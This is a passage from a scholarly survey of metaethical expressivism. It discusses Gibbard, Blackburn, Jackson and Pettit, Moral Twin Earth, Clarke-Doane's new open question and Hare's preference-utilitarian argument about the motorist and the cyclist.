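Quasi-realists can probably do better by using their own account of truth. If calling a moral claim true amounts to agreeing with it, calling it mistaken amounts to disagreeing with it. "My view is stable but mistaken" then amounts to "My view is stable, and eating animals is wrong". The first half describes Nora's mind and the second expresses a moral judgment about eating animals, so they don't contradict each other. Nora can't accept the second half while she is fully convinced of her view, but she can take it seriously if she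 is less than certain. In Gibbard's terms, she then leaves open some combinations of a world where her view is stable and a hyperplan that forbids eating animals.

In his 2009 reply to Egan, Blackburn likewise denied that he has to treat his stable convictions as guaranteed to be true. But if quasi-realists answer this way, they can no longer say that a moral view's correctness consists in surviving improvement. They have to treat improvement as a way of looking for mistakes instead. They then have less to say about what Nora's doubt consists in, when she is not fully settled about eating animals and may have no particular improvement in mind.

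### Planning for someone else

Daskal (2009) raises a related worry in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* about how Gibbard can find fault with other people. Gibbard wants to allow that someone can have all the facts, plan sensibly and still do the wrong thing. In one of Gibbard's examples, Socrates is in prison, choosing between drinking the hemlock and escaping, and his wife Xanthippe considers what to do if she were in his place. After equally calm and full reflection, Socrates would choose the hemlock and Xanthippe would choose escape. She might endorse his planning but condemn his act, concluding that someone in his position should plan by his own reflective judgment, and so plan to drink, even though escaping is the thing to do.

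Daskal doesn't think she can trust Socrates' reflective judgment about what to plan without also trusting it about what to do, since any reason for the first is also a reason for the second. On Gibbard's theory, planning an act means endorsing it, so she seems to endorse both drinking and escaping.

Kurth (2014) replies in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that this is true only if Xanthippe doubts her own judgment. If she is confident that escaping is right, she can set that confidence aside and ask whom she should trust if she were in Socrates' place and came to doubt it. Her answer, "his own reflective judgment", is a contingency plan, like a plan for what to do after winning the lottery, so she can endorse it without withdrawing her view about escaping. This seems right, although it makes her endorsement of Socrates fairly modest, since she is crediting him only with a good fallback.

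Daskal's other case is harder. As Kurth describes it, Mortis is a psychopath who prefers to murder and trusts no adviser except an idealised version of himself who is equally keen on murder. To plan for being Mortis, in Gibbard's sense, we have to imagine having his mind as well as his circumstances. Daskal thinks it would then be unreasonable to deny that murder is the thing to do, because Mortis has no point of view available to him from which he could see what is wrong with it. But we surely want to say that Mortis is making a mistake, even if it isn't his fault.

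Kurth grants that Mortis's preferences commit us to Daskal's verdict about murder, but argues that we can still judge Mortis mistaken. Gibbard arguably needn't grant so much. What we *would* plan if we had Mortis's mind is a psychological question, and the answer may be murder. That is separate from the question of what *to* plan for that case, which we can answer now, with the minds we have, by ruling out murder. Mortis can tell which acts are murders and may be able to refrain from them, even if he can't see why he should. Daskal could insist that it is unfair to require something of a person who can't see the reason for it, but that is a moral claim, and the description of Mortis's mind doesn't settle whether to accept it. An expressivist can treat "He is built to favour murder, but is it the thing for him to do?" as another open question.

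### Whether expressing an attitude means reporting it

All of these defences depend on the difference between expressing an attitude and reporting it. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, argue that expressivists can't maintain the difference. They begin with John Locke's observation that we can't make a word stand for something we don't know. You couldn't join an agreement to call a certain shape "Fred", for example, if you weren't allowed to see the shape. They argue that English speakers likewise couldn't have agreed to use "good" for an attitude they didn't recognise in themselves.

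Jackson and Pettit (2003), in *Locke, expressivism, conditionals*, put the argument in three steps, which in simplified form are:

1. To use a sentence to stand for something's being so is to agree to use it when we believe that it is so and want to convey this.
2. The agreement behind "x is good" is to say it when we believe ourselves to approve of x and want to convey this.
3. So we use "x is good" to stand for our approving of x.

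If expressivism implies that "x is good" is true when the speaker approves of x, it has turned into subjectivism. The question "I approve of it, but is it good?" would then be closed, but it is plainly open. Schroeder describes two further problems. "If I didn't disapprove of murder, it wouldn't be wrong" would be true whoever said it, though nobody has that kind of control over right and wrong. Also, if Sally said that murder is wrong and Jim said that it isn't, Sally would have to admit that what Jim said was true. Stevenson's disagreement in attitude doesn't solve this second problem, since Sally and Jim could have conflicting attitudes and both report them accurately.

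Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar object that an agreement about when to use a word needn't settle what the word is for. We might agree to say "good" when we approve of something without agreeing to use "good" for our approval. Jackson and Pettit reply that some agreements about when to use a sign also settle what it is for. For example, a witness at a police line-up who agrees to nod in front of the man she believes attacked her already knows what the nod is for.

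The witness's nod does stand for the attacker, but the agreement was about what she believes. Expressivists should deny step 2 and say that people use "good" when they approve, without adding that they believe they approve. Jackson and Pettit object that we could hardly have learned to use the word with no idea what our attitudes were. But the same is true of "square" and our beliefs about shapes, and "This is square" still doesn't report a belief.

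Many philosophers think that we say "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" when we consider cancellation likely given rain. Jackson and Pettit also accept that a rule of this kind wouldn't by itself make the sentence true or false. The rule mentions how confident the speaker is, and doesn't require her to have a belief about it. An expressivist can reasonably ask why a rule for "good" shouldn't mention approval in the same direct way. Jackson and Pettit answer that confidence is an epistemic state, one concerned with how things are, and that the only epistemic states expressivists can appeal to are beliefs about attitudes. This assumes that the rules for moral sentences have to mention epistemic states, which expressivists deny.

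Jackson and Pettit make a better point about the comparison with belief. When someone expresses her belief by saying "Snow is white", she states the content of that belief, that snow is white. Expressing approval doesn't work this way. The content of someone's approval of forgiveness is something like *that people forgive*, and "Forgiveness is right" doesn't say that people forgive. Expressivists therefore need a sense of "express" that applies to both kinds of sentence but doesn't mean stating the content of a state of mind.

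Everyday senses of "express" don't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "It is ten o'clock already" can express impatience, but impatience isn't what the sentence means. Schroeder considers four accounts of expression and rejects the three most obvious, including the one on which a sentence expresses a state by sharing its content. He finds Gibbard's account better but unstable, because it commits Gibbard to more than he needs. Schroeder recommends what he calls assertability expressivism. Roughly, the rules of a language determine what state of mind a speaker must be in to assert each sentence properly. For "Grass is green" that state is a belief, and for "Murder is wrong" it is disapproval, but neither sentence has to report the state.

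This answers the charge of subjectivism, but it commits expressivists to a theory of all language. If the parity thesis holds, "Grass is green" must also get its content from the belief it expresses, and most people who wonder about the word "wrong" do not expect the answer to change their view of sentences like that. Gibbard once wrote that almost everyone would accept that words express judgments. Schroeder thinks Gibbard was mistaken, because the uncontroversial ways in which words express judgments are no use to expressivists.

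### "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it"

The parity thesis also has a testable consequence. Moore noticed that "Grass is green, but I don't believe it" sounds very odd, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half commits the speaker to having the belief she then denies having. Woods (2014) points out in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* that if "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval in the same way, "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as odd.

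Woods thinks we can understand someone who makes a moral claim and then denies having the attitude that expressivists say it expresses, even if we wouldn't let her look after our children. He contrasts her with a baseball fan who shouts "Go Red Sox!" and adds that he doesn't support the Red Sox. The cheer can't be false, yet we can't make sense of the fan. So people do notice when someone denies the attitude his words have just expressed, even if the words are only a cheer.

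The baseball example is also a problem for Jackson and Pettit. They grant that "boo" and "hurrah" are neither true nor false, but they attribute this to the words' erratic and personal connection with our feelings. They think moral words follow more exact agreements and so can't lack truth values in the same way. But if the fan is as baffling as Woods says, the agreement about cheering is also fairly exact, and it ties the cheer to an attitude without making the cheer a report.

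Woods concludes that expressivists should probably give up the parity thesis, which would leave them without their standard defence against the charge of subjectivism. They could reply that "disapprove" is the wrong word. Schroeder uses it only as a label for whatever attitude the theory needs, and says that English may have no word for that attitude. On Gibbard's theory, the speaker would have to say something like "Murder is wrong, but I don't accept any standard that rules it out", which sounds odd. Woods answers that this may sound odd only because we hear it as "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it's wrong", which everybody agrees is odd. This is hard to rule out. As an expressivist's description of the attitude gets closer to an ordinary description of moral belief, the sentence sounds odder, but its oddness gives expressivism less support.

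### Judging without planning

Gibbard is more vulnerable to this kind of evidence than other expressivists because he uses it himself. According to Schroeter and Schroeter, Gibbard argues that "I think this is truly the best thing we can do, but I don't favour it" at first seems incoherent to us, much like "He is a bachelor, but he is married". He takes this as evidence that favouring an act is part of judging it best. So when critics produce sentences of the same form that don't seem incoherent, it isn't enough for him to reply that he was never offering a synonym.

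Schroeter and Schroeter argue that Gibbard fails his own test once he replaces the vague idea of favouring with planning. We can coherently think that someone judges an act the right thing to do and yet doesn't plan to do it. Philosophers often treat this as a platitude, because it is one way of saying that weakness of will is possible. Listlessness is perhaps a clearer example. A man who has been depressed for months may be quite sure that he should answer his sister's letter and not be tempted by anything else, yet not plan to answer it, or to do much at all.

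Given how Gibbard stipulates the meaning of "the thing to do", nobody can use that phrase and still ask "but shall I do it?" in the relevant sense. But the stipulation doesn't cover the everyday "ought", and the man's question "I ought to answer, but shall I?" looks open. Sometimes a person who says this has started deliberating again and no longer quite accepts that she ought to do the thing. Sometimes she is only predicting whether she will manage it. Gibbard can accommodate both cases, but neither describes a man who has stopped deliberating and makes no prediction.

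Gibbard's refinement in terms of preferences helps here because it treats a normative judgment as ruling out preferences rather than deciding to act. A person can rule out a preference and still have it, just as people break rules they sincerely set for themselves. So the depressed man may have ruled out leaving the letter unanswered without intending to write. When he then asks "Shall I?", he is asking whether he will do what he has already required of himself, and he is neither missing a fact nor confused about "ought".

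The explanation of openness still works after this change, because it requires only that accepting a description never amounts to ruling out an option. Ruling out an option doesn't have to guarantee that anyone acts. Someone can know everything about the letter and his sister's feelings and still not have ruled out leaving the letter unanswered.

The change does weaken the reason for saying that ruling out isn't a kind of belief. A plan is easy to tell from a belief because a person with a plan acts on it. If the man can require himself to write and never do it, his state looks more like an ordinary conviction that he ought to write. Gibbard can answer that ruling out an option normally leads people to avoid it, and that depression interferes with this effect. But many of his opponents think moral beliefs normally have the same effect. Pettit argued in 2006 that Gibbard's judgments about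 the thing to do are best understood as beliefs, and an expressivist who allows for a lot of weakness of will has fewer ways to resist him. If Pettit is right, Gibbard loses his explanation of the open question, which depends on moral judgment being something other than belief. He needn't become a subjectivist, though, since the beliefs needn't be about the speaker's own plans.

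## Whether expressivism explains openness better than its rivals

To answer Pettit, expressivists have to show that we explain more by treating moral judgments as something other than beliefs. Their case is therefore an inference to the best explanation of three features of our doubts about goodness. We can doubt whether something is good however it is described, the doubt seems to remain even when we have full information, and a person who has it is wondering what to favour or do. Expressivists explain all three by saying that accepting a description of something never includes taking a stand on it.

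### Two names for one property

The ancient names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can ask whether Hesperus is Phosphorus. This puzzled the logician Gottlob Frege because, if a name contributes only the object it names to a sentence's meaning, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" should be as trivial as "Hesperus is Hesperus".

*Open Questions and the Manifest Image* (Kalderon 2004) argues that Frege's puzzle and Moore's open question argument are variants of the same argument and fail for the same reason. *Comments on Mark Kalderon's "The Open Question Argument, Frege's Puzzle* traces both to Leibniz's Law, the principle that if *a* and *b* are the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. In Moore's argument, it is an open question whether everything pleasant is good, but not whether everything good is good, so pleasantness and goodness seem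 to be different properties. Similar reasoning would make Hesperus and Phosphorus two planets, though both are Venus, because someone can doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus without doubting that Hesperus is Hesperus.

*Three Millian Ways to Resolve Open Questions* (Cullison 2009) adds an account of belief. Sarah may accept that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but not that Samuel Clemens did. In Cullison's view, these are the same proposition, which she believes in one way but not in another. People might likewise think of a single property in a moral way, using "good", and in a natural way, using "pleasant".

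He uses the same idea to explain why judging a thing good has a practical effect that judging it pleasant may lack. Suppose a fan wants Twain's autograph and believes that Clemens will sign her book if she waves. She won't wave, because she doesn't know that Clemens is Twain. Or suppose you spent last night in an Atlanta club with the rapper Ludacris, and this morning you hear that the police suspect Chris Bridges of shooting a man in Florida at eleven. If you don't know that Bridges is Ludacris, you can't reasonably conclude that Bridges is innocent. In the same way, someone might judge an outing pleasant without being drawn to it, or without concluding that it is worth pursuing, even if being pleasant and being good are the same thing.

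A referee suggested to Cullison that "It's pleasant, but is it good?" feels more open than "It's good, but is it pleasant?" He replies that someone who remembers that all woodchucks are groundhogs, but has forgotten whether all groundhogs are woodchucks, will also find one question about them more open than the other.

The examples show that the practical effect could come from a way of thinking, without a second property. Gibbard can agree, since he also separates concepts from properties. But in each example the doubt comes from ignorance, and we know how to cure it. The fan will wave once she reads in a biography that Clemens is Twain. A woman who doubts that pleasure is good has no comparable source to consult, and if someone tells her that goodness is pleasantness, he is only asserting what she doubts. Cullison also doesn't explain why the moral way of thinking is the one that moves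 people. If thinking of a thing in the moral way means thinking of it as something to favour, he has accepted a good part of the expressivist's explanation.

### Unobvious definitions and non-natural properties

Other naturalists think "good" has a definition, but one too complicated for us to recognise. People follow the grammar of their language without being able to state its rules, and they may follow rules for "good" in the same way. Jackson and Pettit defend such a theory, called moral functionalism. As McPherson explains in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, they think moral words get their meaning from a network of connections we find compelling. These link moral words to clear cases of wrongdoing, to each other, and to the motives that go with moral judgments. "Wrong" then refers to whatever best fits its place in the network.

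Moral functionalism explains why every short definition of "good" seems to leave something out, and it builds in a connection with motivation. Whether it can explain why the doubt persists is less clear. When a linguist states a rule of English correctly, speakers can test it against sentences they already accept. But expressivists predict that even if someone wrote out the entire moral network and found the property that best fits "wrong", people could still sensibly ask whether acts with that property are wrong. Nobody has written out the network, so this prediction is untested.

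Moore's appeal to a non-natural property easily explains why the doubt recurs and persists, because no natural description mentions the property and the natural facts don't include it. But it doesn't explain why someone who wonders whether a thing has this property is wondering what to do. As McPherson points out, Moore also said little about how our words come to refer to the property or how we could know about it.

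### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalists who compare "good" with "water" must also explain how "good" refers to a property. The philosopher Richard Boyd gave an answer in the 1980s, which Horgan and Timmons (1996) set out in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. Roughly, a word refers to a natural property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising examples and deferring to experts. Boyd's theory explains why "good" has no obvious definition, since speakers can use the word without knowing which property regulates their use of it, just as they can talk about water without knowing chemistry.

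Hilary Putnam had supported this picture of "water" with a thought experiment. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and showers is a different chemical, XYZ. If an Earthling says "My glass is full of water" and her twin replies "Your glass is not full of water", they don't really disagree, because the Earthling means H2O by "water" and her twin means XYZ.

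Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons changed the example in 1991 to test Boyd's theory. They supposed that on Earth a consequentialist property, such as maximising happiness, regulates the use of "right". On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological property that includes some absolute prohibitions regulates it instead. In other respects, people on the two planets use the word alike. They all treat what is "right" as especially important when deciding what to do, and they criticise each other for falling short. In the version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Earthlings resent people who fail to maximise happiness, while their twins resent people who act in ways that nobody could will as a universal law.

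Now suppose that someone can save five people by killing one. An Earthling says "Killing the one is right", and a Twin Earthling says "Killing the one is not right". McPherson's account of the argument against Boyd goes roughly as follows:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. "Right" isn't a word like "now", which can refer to different things while expressing the same concept. So if the references differ, the concepts differ.
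3. If the two speakers are using different concepts, they are talking past each other, like the two people with the glass of water.
4. But they really do disagree about whether to kill the one.
5. So Boyd's theory is false.

The objection to Boyd is that his theory treats people who really disagree as if they were talking past each other. It isn't usually a problem for a theory to imply that people are talking past each other. In an example from Horgan and Timmons, Jones says that the national president is a crook and Smith says that the national president isn't, but they live in different countries, so both may be right. Horgan and Timmons call theories like Boyd's "chauvinistic" because these theories tie a word's meaning too closely to how one group happens to use it.

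Suppose the Earthling learns all the social science, including which property regulates her word "right". If the water model were correct, she would have nothing left to wonder about. Yet after talking to the Twin Earthling, she can sensibly wonder whether he is right about killing the one. Expressivists can explain both their disagreement and why her question stays open, because people on both planets use "right" to settle what to do.

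*The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism* (2016) makes a similar point without imagining a second planet. If we found out that the stuff in our lakes had been XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ. Moral words don't depend in this way on which world turns out to be actual. If we found out that obedience to priests had been regulating our use of "good", most of us would conclude that we had been too obedient, not that goodness is obedience to priests.

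Like Moore's, the argument rules out one naturalist theory at a time, but it is easy to adapt. Horgan and Timmons use it against Jackson and Pettit by imagining that slightly different properties fit the moral network best on the two planets. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) describes it as a threat to any naturalist theory that gives moral words sufficiently definite referents. The argument doesn't help expressivists against Moore, who could say that people on both planets are talking about the same non-natural property.

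### How realists answer

Some realists doubt that Horgan and Timmons have described a real disagreement. David Merli imagines that both planets have finished their moral enquiries. The Earthlings have what they consider decisive objections to deontology, and their twins have what they consider decisive replies, so neither side can persuade the other. Merli thinks we might then doubt that they are discussing the same subject. McPherson asks what it means for an enquiry to be finished. If it only means that people have stopped arguing, propaganda could have stopped them, and they could still share a subject. If it means that they have enquired as they should, the two groups will probably disagree about how one should enquire, and we can run the thought experiment again on that "should".

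Others accept that the two speakers don't disagree, even though we are inclined to say they do. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics who recommend this. Jorn Sonderholm tried in 2013 to show that the intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. A naturalist can hold this view, but the drawback is that she must say that a person trying to stop the Earthling from killing someone isn't contradicting anything the Earthling said.

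David Copp and Merli try to lessen this problem by arguing that the two speakers can disagree about what to do even if they use different concepts. This is plausible, but McPherson asks whether "what to do" is a factual matter on this view. If it is, the thought experiment can presumably be repeated for it. If it isn't, naturalists keep "right" as a descriptive word but let expressivists explain the question that people on both planets care about. Elliott and Isserow argue that naturalists who believe in unobvious definitions have no special difficulty with disagreement between communities.

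A third group of realists accepts that the two speakers share a concept and looks for a better theory of reference. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord calls Moral Twin Earth a serious challenge in *Good on Twin Earth*. He thinks a moral kind regulates "good", and that we identify this kind by moral enquiry. But what counts as moral enquiry may differ between the planets too. Mark van Roojen suggests that some properties are "reference magnets", which attract nearby words because they mark real divisions in the world. If there is only one magnet near the consequentialist and deontological properties, "right" refers to it on both planets.

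A variant of the story makes van Roojen's suggestion less attractive. Suppose the twins have two words. They use one as we use "right", in deliberation and criticism, but a different property regulates it. They apply the other to exactly the acts we call right, but they never use it to guide or criticise anybody. Most people would translate our "right" with the first word. This suggests that a word's role in deciding what to do matters more to its meaning than the property that regulates it.

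Ralph Wedgwood accepts this and remains a realist. He thinks "ought" gets its meaning much as "and" does, from how people reason with it. The rule for "ought" is that someone who believes she ought to do a thing is committed to intending to do it. He argues that intention aims at doing what is worth choosing, and that this aim is enough to determine what "ought" refers to. On this view, people on the other planet mean "ought" by their word only if they follow the same rule, in which case they refer to the same thing we do and can disagree with us.

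Wedgwood comes closest to matching the expressivist explanation. He can explain why no description of an act means "You ought to do it", since the rule about intending doesn't apply to descriptions, and why the question concerns what to do. But he has to assume that intention has a built-in aim that picks out some acts as worth choosing, whatever the person intending them thinks, while expressivists need only the rule. The rule alone doesn't show that "ought" has no reference, however, so Moral Twin Earth counts much more heavily against Boyd than against Wedgwood.

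### Open questions about meaning

Gibbard argued in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) that claims about what words mean are claims about what we ought to do, partly because they raise open questions like Moore's. He imagines two philosophers, Jerry and Tyler, who know all the facts about how Jenny and her neighbours speak. Jenny is disposed to call all and only green things "green". Her neighbours are disposed to use the word for green things until a certain time and for blue things afterwards. Jerry thinks a word's meaning depends on the speaker, so Jenny's "green" means green. Tyler thinks it depends on the community, so her "green" means "grue", a philosopher's word for green until that time and blue afterwards. They agree about everything else but still seem to disagree about something real.

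In *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*, Baker replies that this sort of openness is very common. People can know all about a human being's conception, birth, first word and first long-term plan, yet disagree about when the person began to exist. They can even disagree about whether the Pope is a bachelor. We don't need an attitude or plan to explain these disputes, because speakers can share a concept and have different theories of how to analyse it.

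Baker then tries a harder test, using a philosopher from Hare's cannibal island. The cannibal has the same facts about Jenny as Jerry and Tyler, but he says her "green" means red, and he disagrees with them just as wildly about all her other words. He seems to be talking about something other than meaning, rather than offering a surprising theory of it. Hare's original cannibals, by contrast, could disagree with the missionary about nearly everything and still be talking about what is good.

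Gibbard might ask us to imagine that the cannibal urges Jenny to call red things "green". But Jerry and Tyler might urge this too, without changing their minds about what her word means, if a demon threatened mass torture unless she did it. Baker explains the difference by saying that a theory of meaning has to explain most of what people actually do with words, whereas a theory of goodness doesn't have to explain what people do. If someone told us that nobody had ever done what they ought, we would find it depressing but understand it.

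"Meaning" also differs from "right" in a Twin Earth test. Jerry and Tyler might discover that "meaning" is ambiguous, with private meaning explaining some facts about language and public meaning explaining others. It is much harder to imagine consequentialists and deontologists discovering that "right" is ambiguous between what each side recommends, and that their long dispute was only about words.

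This is a problem for Gibbard's theory of meaning but not for his theory of "ought", since words like "good" pass the tests that "meaning" fails. It also means that expressivists shouldn't rely much on the fact that doubt can survive full information, which isn't unique to morality. Better evidence for them is that people with radically different standards can still disagree about what is good. Baker takes no position on whether this supports expressivism, and he mentions Moore's kind of realism as another possible explanation.

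### What ordinary speakers hear

Nearly all this evidence comes from how sentences sound to philosophers. There seems to be no published experiment in which ordinary speakers grant that a thing fits some description and then say whether its goodness is still in doubt.

*Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes using experiments to test whether people hear a contradiction in sentences like "Tom is cruel, but he is not bad". If they don't, a negative evaluation of Tom isn't part of what "cruel" means. Researchers could adapt this method to test "That evening was pleasant, but it wasn't good". This would help with Frankena's hedonist, who thinks the evening sentence is a contradiction, but it wouldn't show whether people's doubts survive full information.

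Surveys have examined the related question of whether people think morality is objective. Most participants in a study by Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. This result weakens the objection to expressivism that people have always taken "good" to describe an objective fact. It gives expressivists little support, though, since a subjectivist or a relativist would expect the same result. Bush and Moss also argue, in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, that most participants in this kind of research don't interpret the questions as researchers intend. If they are right, the surveys are poor evidence of what people think morality is.

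### The new open question

Justin Clarke-Doane has recently given an argument against Timothy Williamson that doesn't depend on how anyone hears moral sentences. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson argues that moral talk often expresses mind-independent truths, many of which we know. He thinks properties are plentiful, so a moral word can easily stand for one. If two communities use "good" for different properties, he sees no reason why both can't be stating truths.

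Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts all this and asks what use the truths are. Suppose a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows everything about both properties. She knows that she ought to kill the one to save the five, and that she "twin-ought" not to, where "twin-ought" translates the other planet's word. She still has to decide whether to kill someone, and neither piece of knowledge seems to settle it. Adding that she ought to be guided by what she ought to do won't help, because she also twin-ought to be guided by what she twin-ought to do. An expert on language could tell her which property the English word "ought" picks out, but that wouldn't give her a reason to kill anyone.

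Williamson could answer that a person can know what she ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane replies that the visitor is still working out what to do, so her problem isn't a lack of motivation. Williamson also suggests that one community's distinction may be more natural than the other's, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one community's word happens to track a chemical element. We wouldn't conclude that its members have better taste. If "natural" is itself a term of approval, the other planet will have its own version of that term.

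Denying that the twin property exists does not help either. The visitor would then have only one property to consider, but she could still ask what to do about it, as Blackburn says we can about any fact.

Williamson's most promising reply is that asking what to do is the same as asking what one ought to do, so anyone who knows the answer to one question knows the answer to both. Parfit said much the same to Blackburn. Clarke-Doane asks whether it is a fact that the visitor settles her question by knowing what she ought to do. If it is, there is also a fact that knowing what she twin-ought to do "twin-settles" it, and she still has to choose. If it isn't, a commitment or an intention settles the question, as non-cognitivists say. An intention can end her deliberation because she can't both kill the one and not kill him.

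A realist can resist this dilemma by comparing action with reasoning. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, still has to draw the conclusion. If we tell her that she ought to draw it, she has another premise but still has to draw the conclusion. We don't usually infer from this that her beliefs left some non-factual question open. Similarly, Williamson could say that a rational person who knows what she ought to do forms the intention, and that she needs no extra fact to connect the two. Clarke-Doane will reply that "twin-rational" people form the opposite intention. But the visitor may be rational in our sense, and then she will treat the twin-ought as a fact about local customs. Clarke-Doane has shown that she still has to decide, whatever facts she knows, but not that it would be sensible for her to hesitate.

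Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't obviously support expressivism about moral words. Its premise is that "ought" describes something, and its conclusion is that knowing the description doesn't settle what to do. A person could therefore accept realism about "ought" and "good" and expressivism only about the question of what to do, as Copp and Merli's reply to Moral Twin Earth suggests. Clarke-Doane thinks this realism might then be of little practical interest. Someone deciding whether to save a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can help, but doesn't also need to know that helping would be good.

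To reach expressivism about "ought", we have to add that people who ask what they ought to do are already asking what to do. Gibbard believes this, but it makes the new open question hard for him to use in support of his view. If "All things considered, I ought to kill the one, but what shall I do?" sounds perfectly sensible, that counts against his view, as the depressed man's question about his sister's letter did.

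Gibbard can use the argument only in a conditional form. If "ought" merely stated a fact, we could know what we ought to do and still have to decide what to do. People normally treat the answer to "What ought I to do?" as settling that decision, so "ought" probably does more than state a fact. This doesn't refute realism, since Wedgwood's realism also gives "ought" a role in forming intentions. The argument is even harder to extend to "wrong", because we can easily understand Foot's villain.

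## How far facts and consistency can narrow a moral attitude

Even if no description of a thing settles whether it is good, facts can settle a great deal for anyone who asks, because that person already favours some things and opposes others. It is harder to say whether facts can also lead people who start with different attitudes to agree. Hare and Gibbard both argued that facts and consistency together can do this, and both ended up close to utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever is best for everyone in total.

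### One new fact

Gibbard gives the example of someone driving to work. She is late and thinks she ought to keep going. Then she sees that she will kill a child unless she stops, and she thinks she ought to stop. The new fact reverses her judgment without changing what matters to her, since she already cared more about a child's life than about being on time.

The fact doesn't entail her new judgment. A driver who put punctuality first could see the same child and drive on without being confused about the facts or the word "ought". But hardly anyone has those priorities, and people who agree about what matters can settle many disputes just by finding out what will happen.

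Gibbard thinks that facts about ourselves might help in the same way. Suppose someone decides that she judges best when she has full information vividly in mind and is alert, engaged and dispassionate. If a psychologist could tell her what she would conclude about a hard case in those conditions, she could adopt that conclusion. And if everyone agreed on the best conditions for judging, the hard parts of ethics would become questions of psychology. But on Gibbard's view, the claim that judgments made in these conditions are the ones to trust expresses a plan to trust them, not a psychological finding. People who accept all the findings can still disagree about whether to trust those judgments.

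Consistency can also force people to change their attitudes, even when they have no facts left to learn. Gibbard illustrates this with a puzzle from Richard Zeckhauser. Someone makes you play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but lets you pay to remove a bullet. Most people would pay less to remove one bullet out of four than to remove the only bullet. Yet removing one of four lowers your chance of dying from 4/6 to 3/6. The chances would be the same if you had to play first with three bullets and then, if you survived, with two that you could pay to remove. It seems obvious that you should pay more to remove two bullets than to remove one, when either payment empties the gun. So you should apparently pay more to remove one of the four.

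Gibbard accepts this conclusion and gives up the original intuition. Critics of standard decision theory would rather reject one of the steps, such as the assumption that only the overall chance of dying matters. Consistency requires us to drop at least one of these attitudes but doesn't determine which.

### Changing places with the cyclist

Hare always held that facts alone entail no imperative, but he came to think that once we know what other people prefer, the meaning of "ought" leaves us very little choice about what to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early version of this argument from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A man can have his debtor put in prison, but he also owes money to someone else. He can say "I will put him in prison" without difficulty. If he says "I *ought* to put him in prison", he commits himself to a principle on which his own creditor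 should do the same to him, which he is unlikely to want. Even if he owed nothing, he would be prescribing prison for himself if he were ever in the debtor's position.

In 1963 Hare admitted that a "fanatic" could escape this argument. Someone who believes so strongly in harsh treatment for debtors that he would willingly go to prison if he were one can prescribe it for everyone. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to answer the fanatic by taking into account the strength of people's preferences.

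Hare's main example there concerns a motorist who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park. Say that his preference for moving it has a strength of +4, and that the cyclist's preference against this has a strength of −3. As Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, points out, Hare more or less takes it for granted that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, which is very controversial. If we grant him this, the argument runs as follows:

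1. If the motorist judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he prescribes the same thing for every case exactly like this one, whoever occupies each position.
2. His prescription therefore covers an imaginary case in which he is the cyclist. He has to imagine having the cyclist's body, character and desires as well as his bicycle.
3. In that case he would have a preference of −3 against anyone's moving the bicycle.
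4. If he fully represents this to himself, he acquires a preference of −3 *now* about what should happen to him in that case.
5. He then has two preferences, +4 about the actual case and −3 about the imaginary one, and he needs a single prescription for both.
6. He should weigh them as he would weigh two preferences of his own if the bicycle in the way were his. The result is 4 − 3 = +1, so he ought to move it.

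If the cyclist's preference had a strength of −6, the total would be −2 and the motorist ought to leave the bicycle alone. Anyone who reasons this way will prescribe whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, a view called preference utilitarianism. The fanatic's ideal counts as one more preference, and Hare thinks he is guilty of a kind of egoism if he lets it override other people's stronger preferences.

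### The conditional reflection principle

Step 4, the most surprising one, is what Gibbard called the conditional reflection principle, on which if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Hare liked the 1988 essay in which Gibbard named it, and Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, quotes his comment that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right". Suffering is the clearest example of the principle. Hare thought that nobody can fully know how bad another person's suffering is without being just as averse to suffering like that in the other person's place.

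This may look like a problem for expressivists, because if fully knowing about someone's suffering brings an attitude with it, then completely accepting a description of that suffering seems to settle what to favour. Hare answered that the attitude comes from the word "I", which he took to be partly prescriptive. When the motorist thinks of the person in the imaginary case as himself, he expresses a special concern for what that person wants. A description of the cyclist contains no such concern until the motorist imagines himself as the cyclist. This preserves the rule about imperatives, but it also means that facts about the cyclist don't produce the attitude by themselves.

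Rabinowicz objects to the principle with the example of a sadist. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain. Knowing this doesn't make me want to cause pain even in the case where I am a sadist. I regard that preference as corrupt and don't endorse it. Rabinowicz suggests that we could qualify the principle to exclude such cases. But judging which preferences are corrupt is itself an evaluation, and we would have to make it before we had weighed anything.

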